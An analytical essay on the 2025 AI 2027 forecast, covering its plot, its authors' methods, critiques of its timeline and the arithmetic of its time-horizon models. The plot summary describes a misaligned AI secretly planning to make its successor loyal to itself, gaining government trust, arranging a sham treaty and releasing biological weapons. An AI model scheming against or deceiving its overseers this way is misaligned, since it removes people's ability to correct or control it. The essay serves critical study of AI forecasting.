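# AI 2027's fast-takeoff timeline, the charge of science-fiction extrapolation, and the record of past technology forecasts

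## What AI 2027 predicts and how it was made

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and the early 2030s. It appeared online on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027. Research then speeds up so much that an artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, exists by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030.

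The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, published AI 2027. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until he broke with it in 2024. He had written a similar scenario in 2021, and AI 2027 cites that scenario's accuracy in its own support. His co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the others' drafts in a more engaging style.

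The authors say they wrote AI 2027 because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) within five years, and hardly anyone had set out a plausible path to it. They say they were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending anything. The AI Futures Project also invited criticism, offering $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland gave another motive, that a story reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the subject feel more real. That is a good reason to write a story, but vividness doesn't make the story more likely to be true.

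### The story

The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025 the public gets its first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. They look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in practice. Coding agents, however, already save some programmers hours or days. Meanwhile, OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres in the world and focuses on AI that can help with AI research.

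By early 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could on their own. China, short of advanced chips, begins to merge its AI companies' research into one national effort. By late 2026, AI has started to take some jobs, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil.

Most of the scenario's major events happen in 2027. In January, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3 follows in March and can do all the coding in AI research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times faster than with humans alone, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other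 parts of the work become bottlenecks. By about August, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research as a whole and soon makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its training rewarded success at tasks, with no way to distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice warning signs, and in October an insider leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

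In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is superintelligent by December 2027 and gradually gains the government's trust. Robot factories multiply in 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace treaty that serves their own goals, and in mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models that reason in readable English. It reaches superintelligence in April 2028, this time under the control of a small committee of executives and officials. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course of events. Lifland told AXRP that they also tried to write a good ending with a longer and safer slowdown, but could not make the geopolitics look realistic.

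Four milestones mark the path to superintelligence in the race ending:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | All the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research at a level vastly above the best human | November 2027 |
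| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

To count as a superhuman coder, an AI must be fast and inexpensive to run as well as excellent at coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

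### Time horizons, takeoff and the progress multiplier

The published case for an early superhuman coder relies on one measurement, the **time horizon**, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The AI itself may need much less time. AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, so the same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%.

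METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If this **doubling time** held, a horizon of 15 minutes would become 30 minutes after seven months and an hour after fourteen. Growth is **exponential** if the doubling time stays fixed and **superexponential** if it keeps shrinking. In Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

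Suppose the first doubling takes ten months. On an exponential trend, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) take 100 months. On the superexponential trend, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so ten of them take about 65 months. The total time can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, unlike an exponential curve. Lifland defends this feature by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would, in effect, have an infinite time horizon.

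**Takeoff** is the period from AI that automates coding to AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. In the race ending, it lasts nine months, from March to December 2027. A takeoff of about a year or less counts as fast. Many sceptics think takeoff would last decades.

A feedback loop drives the fast timeline, as better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. AI 2027 measures the loop's strength with a **progress multiplier**, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, one week brings as much progress as five weeks of unaided human work. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is only about five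 times faster. A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limits of research. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would run out of the same improvements in 36.5 days.

### How the authors built it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they were not steering towards any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game in which players take the roles of governments, companies and other actors. The version the project later offered takes around four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to Manifund's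 *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page. More than 100 people commented on the scenario, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in technical AI.

Drafting and war games are good for finding holes in a plot, and may well show what a frightened government would consider doing, but they cannot show how quickly software improves. The authors published five research supplements to address questions of that kind, covering computing power, the time until a superhuman coder (timelines), the time from there to superintelligence (takeoff), the goals that AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies against theft. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research.

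Lifland gave AXRP a more complicated account. The computing forecasts came early and went more or less straight into the text. For AI goals, the authors first listed hypotheses, then wrote the one they thought most likely into the story. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

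The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, more than a year before METR released its time horizons, and not from the published models. As Lifland recalls it, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. This does not make 2027 a bad guess, but it does mean that the models are better seen as a later check on the guess than as its source. An error in the models would make the original intuition neither stronger nor weaker.

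AI 2027 acknowledges in its foreword that "much of this is guesswork". The authors consider the part up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded, because there they mostly extended straight lines through data on computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound, and the authors say that AI could progress from a research engineer's level to superiority over all humans up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

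### The most likely year and the median

A **scenario** is one concrete story of how events could go. It is almost certain to be wrong in its details, and its authors know this. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would acquire the particular goals it has in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this problem, because the story would then never include a shock with a 3% chance each month. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, such a shock has about a 63% chance of happening at least once.

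Forecasters express uncertainty about a date by spreading probability over many years. For example, at the start of 2026, a forecaster might give a new technology a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after that. On a graph, the curve rises steeply to a peak at 2027 and then falls slowly into a long tail on the right, a shape statisticians call right-skewed. It is common in forecasts of inventions, because an invention cannot arrive before today but can be delayed by decades.

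In this invented example, the **mode**, or single most likely year, is 2027. The **median**, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is in 2030, when the running total of probability first passes 50%. So someone can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is an 84% chance that the technology will arrive in another year.

The position of the authors in April 2025 was much like this. They regarded 2027 as the most likely year, or close to it, and put their medians later. For the superhuman coder, Lifland, his co-author Nikola Jurkovic and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch published these figures:

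| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. All three medians are later than the story's date of March 2027, and FutureSearch's is later by about six years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and both had moved to later dates by January 2026.

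When drafting began, 2027 was both Kokotajlo's median forecast and the year he considered most likely. His median moved to 2028 shortly before publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the scenario kept its 2027 date because Kokotajlo still considered that year the most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast. The AI Futures Project has since complained about news reports that treated 2027 as a confident prediction, but conceded that it had not displayed its medians very prominently.

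Lifland gave more than half of the probability to years after 2027, so his forecast will not have failed if 2027 ends without a superhuman coder. But a range that runs from 2026 to beyond 2050 is very hard to prove wrong, and waiting for the date to pass will not settle much. It is more useful to ask how much of the path to superintelligence rests on evidence and how much on judgement, and how similar earlier forecasts about AI and other technologies have turned out.

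## What the charge of science-fiction extrapolation can mean

*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column syndicated in The Star, called AI 2027 "rigorously researched science fiction" the week the forecast came out. The columnist disagreed with parts of the forecast but thought it worth making. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, was harsher, telling the columnist that it didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Farhadi might have been objecting to the story form, the length of the extrapolation, the amount of guesswork, or the idea that AI could speed up its own development so much. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

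### Four different objections

The **fiction objection** is that a forecast's vivid detail persuades readers when its evidence does not. The objection is about how confident readers become, so a forecast can be open to it and still be true. Its main advocate is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. A New York Times columnist raised a milder version, worrying that a dramatic story leaves out boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well.

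The **extrapolation objection** is that AI 2027 extends a trend far outside the range of its data. The best measured 80% time horizon was then 15 minutes, but Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* notes that the superexponential curve takes AI from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about ten doublings in twelve months, while METR's seven-month doubling time would give fewer than two. The reviewer expects coding agents to improve quickly, but thinks the argument for the steeper curve is too weak to support such an important conclusion. Marcus goes further and says AI 2027 assumes that every exponential continues indefinitely. This isn't quite fair, since AI 2027 allows for diminishing returns and hard limits.

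The **judgement objection** is that AI 2027 presents personal opinion as the output of a model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that human researchers working alone would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. Estimates like this go into a simulation, along with guesses about how much AI would speed up the work. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the simulation gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence. The wide range makes the uncertainty plain, but a date as specific as April 2028 looks like a finding. Inference's reviewer thought the scenario read like a "backwards rationalisation", and the blogger titotal later criticised the model behind the superhuman-coder date on technical grounds.

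Kokotajlo and Lifland have conceded much of this. In December 2025 the takeoff forecast received the same disclaimer about intuitive judgement as the timelines forecast. Readers of the supplement could already see the guesswork, because it says "We don't know" just before estimating how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. Still, a date produced by a simulation deserves no more trust than the guesses that went into it.

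The **mechanism objection** is that the story depends on AI improving AI more strongly than anyone had observed when it was written. AI 2027 gives progress multipliers of 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent one and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. Marcus denies that it gives any causal mechanism. In the story, Agent-2 gets smarter every day by training on synthetic data, which are examples generated by AI systems. Marcus points out that this works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to make such data about, for example, a drone war between India and Pakistan.

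That is a good question about Agent-2, but Marcus overstates the general point. AI 2027 does describe a mechanism, in which fast, cheap coders cut the time between having an idea and running the experiment, and later systems choose better experiments. But it had no measurement of how strong the effect would be. Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten that the case rested partly on "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" and partly on a survey. The AI researchers surveyed mostly expected to work "somewhat faster" with many AI helpers and no extra computing power. Inference's reviewer, who thinks companies are shorter of computing power for experiments than of people to write code, guessed that superhuman coders would make research between 20% and three times faster.

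### How a story can carry the weight

Marcus identified the literary techniques in AI 2027 with help from a novelist, Ewan Morrison. One is to change the subject from technology to politics when the technology becomes hard to explain. Readers learn about the President's briefing on Agent-3, for instance, and his reaction makes the system seem real, but they learn much less about how OpenBrain built it. Marcus also thinks that the language shifts from neutral to emotional, and that interactive graphs and citations make a thriller look like science.

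Some of his criticism is mistaken. He treats "neuralese recurrence" as Star Trek vocabulary, but it refers to a specific idea, AI that reasons in strings of numbers instead of English words. He also complains that AI 2027 gives no estimates of how likely other outcomes are, then discusses an appendix in which its forecasters give some probability to superhuman coding arriving after 2050. He calls that appendix thoughtful, but says it shows at most that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027.

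*AI 2027* has two endings, but they share one timeline until the committee votes, and the authors wrote no second scenario with a different pace. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Five scenarios don't supply probabilities either, but readers are less likely to mistake any one of them for the forecast.

The psychology behind Marcus's complaint is the **conjunction fallacy**. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen alone, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how readily people break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable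 that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well each option fits Linda and answer as if that were its probability.

Their test of forecasters is closer to AI 2027. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but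 the forecasters rated the more detailed story over three times as likely even though it could not be more likely. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but potentially very misleading as the main way of judging probability. This supports the fiction objection, because the theft of Agent-2's weights, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote make AI 2027 more believable even though each makes the complete story less probable. But the fallacy is to judge a story more probable than one of its parts. Superintelligence by the end of 2027 is one part of this story, so it is at least as probable as the whole plot. The plot is a poor guide to that probability, but the fallacy gives no reason to think it is low.

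### Many steps that must all hold

Marcus also calls AI 2027 "a house of improbable longshots", in which one late development delays everything after it. He supposes that the story needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined chance of about 1 in 26 billion. He says that 5% is generous, but he doesn't list the eight conditions. The result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. At 50% each, the combined chance would be 1 in 256, and at 80% it would be about 1 in 6.

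A less extreme version of the charge is a more serious problem for AI 2027. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening on time. The chance that all ten happen on time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So a reader can be right to find every page of a scenario plausible even though the scenario as a whole will probably not happen.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the steps are independent, and in AI 2027 they are not. If AI turns out to be very good at writing research code, it will probably be better at other parts of research too. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI can learn to do AI research quickly, in which case each step has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has only a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all ten happening is now about 45%.

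Many of the steps are also unnecessary to the core claim. China could fail to steal anything, the *New York Times* could miss the story, and OpenBrain could still build a superintelligence in 2027. If the claim needs only four of the ten steps, and each has an independent 80% chance of happening, its probability is 41%. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much lower. They show that we learn little from multiplying the steps' probabilities until someone has said which steps are necessary and how they depend on each other.

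Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, calls the misuse of this method the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, whereas prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

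According to Yudkowsky, people forget to update their estimates from one stage to the next. The probability that three stages all succeed is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so the probability of a later stage should be the one a forecaster would hold after seeing all the earlier stages succeed. People also overlook alternative routes to the same outcome and are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look impossible.

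Not everyone agrees that breaking a forecast into stages is a fallacy. Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along, and he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a tournament called the Good Judgement Project broke questions into stages all the time. So the method seems sound, and Marcus's use of it is weak because he assumed both that the stages were independent and that the 5% figure was right.

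### Late or never

A step that doesn't happen on time may also still happen later. If each of the ten independent steps has a 20% chance of taking an extra year, the chance of no delay is still 11%, but the chance of finishing the whole sequence no more than two years late is about 68%. Marcus himself says that a failed longshot moves the timeline back, perhaps by decades. This argument is a serious criticism of the date, but a much weaker one of the claim that superintelligence is coming.

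MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by a single author who does not speak for the institute, makes much the same criticism of the date. The author admires the scenario and shares its fear that AI will kill everyone, but calls it "unrealistically smooth". Repeatedly writing the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of basing a schedule on everything going to plan. Real projects run into wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but the author argues that they can't speed it up as much as others can slow it down, because a step planned for three months can finish at most three months early but can finish years late.

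For this reason the essay puts the median story at around 2030 or 2031, and predicts that people will look back on AI 2027 and think it was too fast. The bias it describes is real. The authors' published medians already allowed for some of it, but the story's dates did not, so anyone who planned around those dates would have left no room for accidents.

### The case for a concrete story

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They think it is still worth attempting, just as armed forces find it worth gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. They say that working through the whole picture makes them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They also say that making definite predictions, and recording other people's disagreements, lets everyone see years later who was right.

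AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example of the first benefit. While drafting a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the team realised that each side would need to verify the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They went back and added an urgent programme to develop it. They might never have noticed the gap if they had only called for a treaty in the abstract.

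The same essay acknowledges the drawbacks of presenting a forecast as a story. A scenario has to follow a single path, and its writers can hardly say that "with 38% probability" the government takes over an AI company. Readers can't tell which details matter to the argument. The writers may also become too confident, because people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The project therefore accepts much of the fiction objection and applies it to writers as well as readers. Its remedies are footnotes, supplements and more scenarios, which only help people who read them.

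### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

Even if a story misleads readers about probability, its central claim isn't false just because it comes from fiction. Atomic weapons, for example, appeared in fiction before anyone knew how to build them.

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war fought with "atomic bombs". He dedicated it to *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that he owed long passages to its eleventh chapter. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the bomb to the same source. Scientists already knew that radium releases an enormous amount of energy over thousands of years, and Wells supposed that someone would find a way to release it quickly. The novel dates this discovery to 1933, attributes it to "a wonderful combination of induction, intuition, and luck",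 and sets the war in 1956. Marcus's complaint that Agent-2 just happens by magic would apply to this discovery too.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. According to Today in Science History, which quotes the next day's *Times*, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine". Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends him on the grounds that he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new particle accelerator, a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. He was right about that method, but the remark as reported was much broader. Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a cable story in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

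The physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel while living in Berlin, which he left around the beginning of April 1933, according to his *Reminiscences*. He didn't take it for a prophecy at the time. In London that autumn he read Rutherford's remark, most likely in the journal *Nature*, according to The New York Review of Books, and objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. As he thought about it, he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If each reaction released particles that set off more than one further reaction, the process would grow without an accelerator driving every step.

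Szilard did not yet know which element would do this. His patent got the core idea right, but Nuclear Secrecy Blog calls its details "a confused mess", and he would not commit to the neutron as the particle responsible. Scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, eleven years before the date of the war in the novel.

Wells, a novelist, was right about atomic energy, while Rutherford, the leading experimentalist in the field, was wrong despite having far better data. Rutherford inferred from the failure of one method that every method would fail. Wells was right because Soddy's physics showed that the energy was there, and using that physics in a novel did not affect its soundness. But Soddy's evidence concerned what was possible and gave Wells no reason to choose 1933, so it was luck that Szilard had his idea that year. One famous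 success also does not show how often science-fiction writers are right, because measuring that would require counting their failures too.

### What would settle each objection

| Objection | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | In a randomised trial, people who read the story give superintelligence by 2027 a higher probability than people who read the same claims and data without a plot | The two groups give similar probabilities |
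| Extrapolation | Time horizons fall well below the curve as tasks get longer, or other curves fit the past data equally well and give very different dates | Measurements on tasks lasting weeks and months stay close to the curve |
| Judgement | The forecast dates hardly move when the data change, but move by years when the authors change their guesses | The data largely fix the dates, or the same forecasters' guesses about similar quantities have proved accurate |
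| Mechanism | AI does nearly all the coding at a leading company, yet algorithms improve little faster, because experiments still need the same computing power | Measured progress multipliers come close to 5 at that stage, and keep rising as AI takes over the rest of research |

Only the extrapolation and mechanism objections depend on how AI develops. Researchers could test the fiction objection now with a few hundred volunteers, and anyone with the authors' code can test the judgement objection by changing the inputs. If superintelligence did arrive in December 2027, readers might still have believed the forecast because of its plot, and its authors might still have reached the right date by guessing.

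## The forecast date for a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic built two computer models to support a date around March 2027 for the superhuman coder. Both combine METR's time-horizon measurements with guesses. Most of the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and doing it shows which inputs change the date.

### How METR measured time horizons

METR's March 2025 study tested 12 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 170 software tasks that take people between two seconds and eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR timed people doing the tasks. For most tasks, it used the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. It counted a few research-engineering tasks with a fixed eight-hour limit as eight-hour tasks, and an AI passed those if it matched the average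 human score.

The people were competent but not always experts in the task, and they hadn't worked with the code before. Lifland and Jurkovic note that on real issues from METR's own codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as they would have if they had known the code. So a "one-hour task" may take an insider ten minutes, and an AI's time horizon looks longer than it would if measured against the company's own engineers.

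METR then fits a curve to each AI's results, giving its chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the equation round gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, in the form that appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

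horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1. The AI then succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4) = 15 minutes. With a smaller β, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon falls further below the 50% horizon.

Finally, METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the points from 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line, whose slope gives the seven-month doubling time (7.5 months at 80% success). From 2024 onwards the doubling time was only about 3.5 months, but that figure rested on few models, and nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. METR itself extrapolated that AI would complete month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

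METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work by itself, which is a common misreading. The tasks used to measure it are also cleaner than real work, and METR repeats this caveat in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. Code that passes an automatic test may still be unusable. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

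### Extending the trend

The simpler of the two timeline models, time-horizon extension, starts with the best AI's 80% horizon in March 2025. It estimates how long the trend will take to reach the horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need.

The extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic set the endpoint at 1.5 months and Lifland set it at 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those are about 250 and 20,000 hours.

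The co-authors' estimates differed eightyfold because they started from different considerations. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate its coding. He raised the figure to ten years on METR's test because the test leaves out much of what makes real projects hard, and because the people METR timed were slower than a company's best engineers. Jurkovic noted that people fail at long tasks too, and that METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same standard. AI might therefore overtake people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. Both gave wide ranges, and Lifland's ran from one month to 1,200 years.

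AI 2027 estimates a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The estimate is a compromise between METR's long-run rate of 7 months, its recent rate of 3.5 months, and a rate of 2.5 months on a version of SWE-bench. AI 2027 acknowledges that the long-run trend is the most robust.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assigned probabilities to different shapes of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. Their main argument for superexponential growth was that each extra doubling of task length should require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two days may be a bigger step. They admitted that this might be true of people but not of AI.

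If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, *n* superexponential doublings take

*S* = *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹*T*

Multiplying by 0.9 gives the same series shifted along by one term. Subtracting it from the original leaves 0.1*S* = *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ), and so

*S* = (*T*/0.1)(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The bracket never exceeds 1, so with *T* at 4.5 months the total never exceeds 45 months. Forty-five months from March 2025 is December 2028, so any threshold, even one of a million years, would be reached before then.

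Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. Reaching 20,000 hours takes about 16.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |

The superexponential curve reaches its limit at 45 months, which is coincidentally also the time that ten exponential doublings take. The authors' disagreement about the threshold makes a difference of 28 months on the exponential curve but only about eight on the superexponential one, because the later doublings there are so short.

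These dates are all too late for the AI 2027 scenario, but the model makes three more adjustments. It adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI in-house than they release. Then it speeds up progress throughout, on the grounds that AI will already be helping with AI research. This help makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives.

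Although the multiplier applies only to algorithms, it shortens the forecast substantially. With Jurkovic's central figures and the exponential curve, the time falls from 49 months (45 plus four for speed and cost) to about 29. The "exponential" version of the model therefore isn't exponential by the time it produces a date. Both authors' published medians were 2027.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering problems on which an AI can score well above a typical human expert. Skilled people had median scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 with the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores,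 with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reaches that score in 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't a superhuman coder. The problems come with automatic scoring and need little knowledge of a large codebase, and each is a single self-contained project. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each one. These were their central estimates:

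| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The simulation draws a value for each gap from a wide range, adds the values, and applies the same kind of research speed-up as before. Its medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

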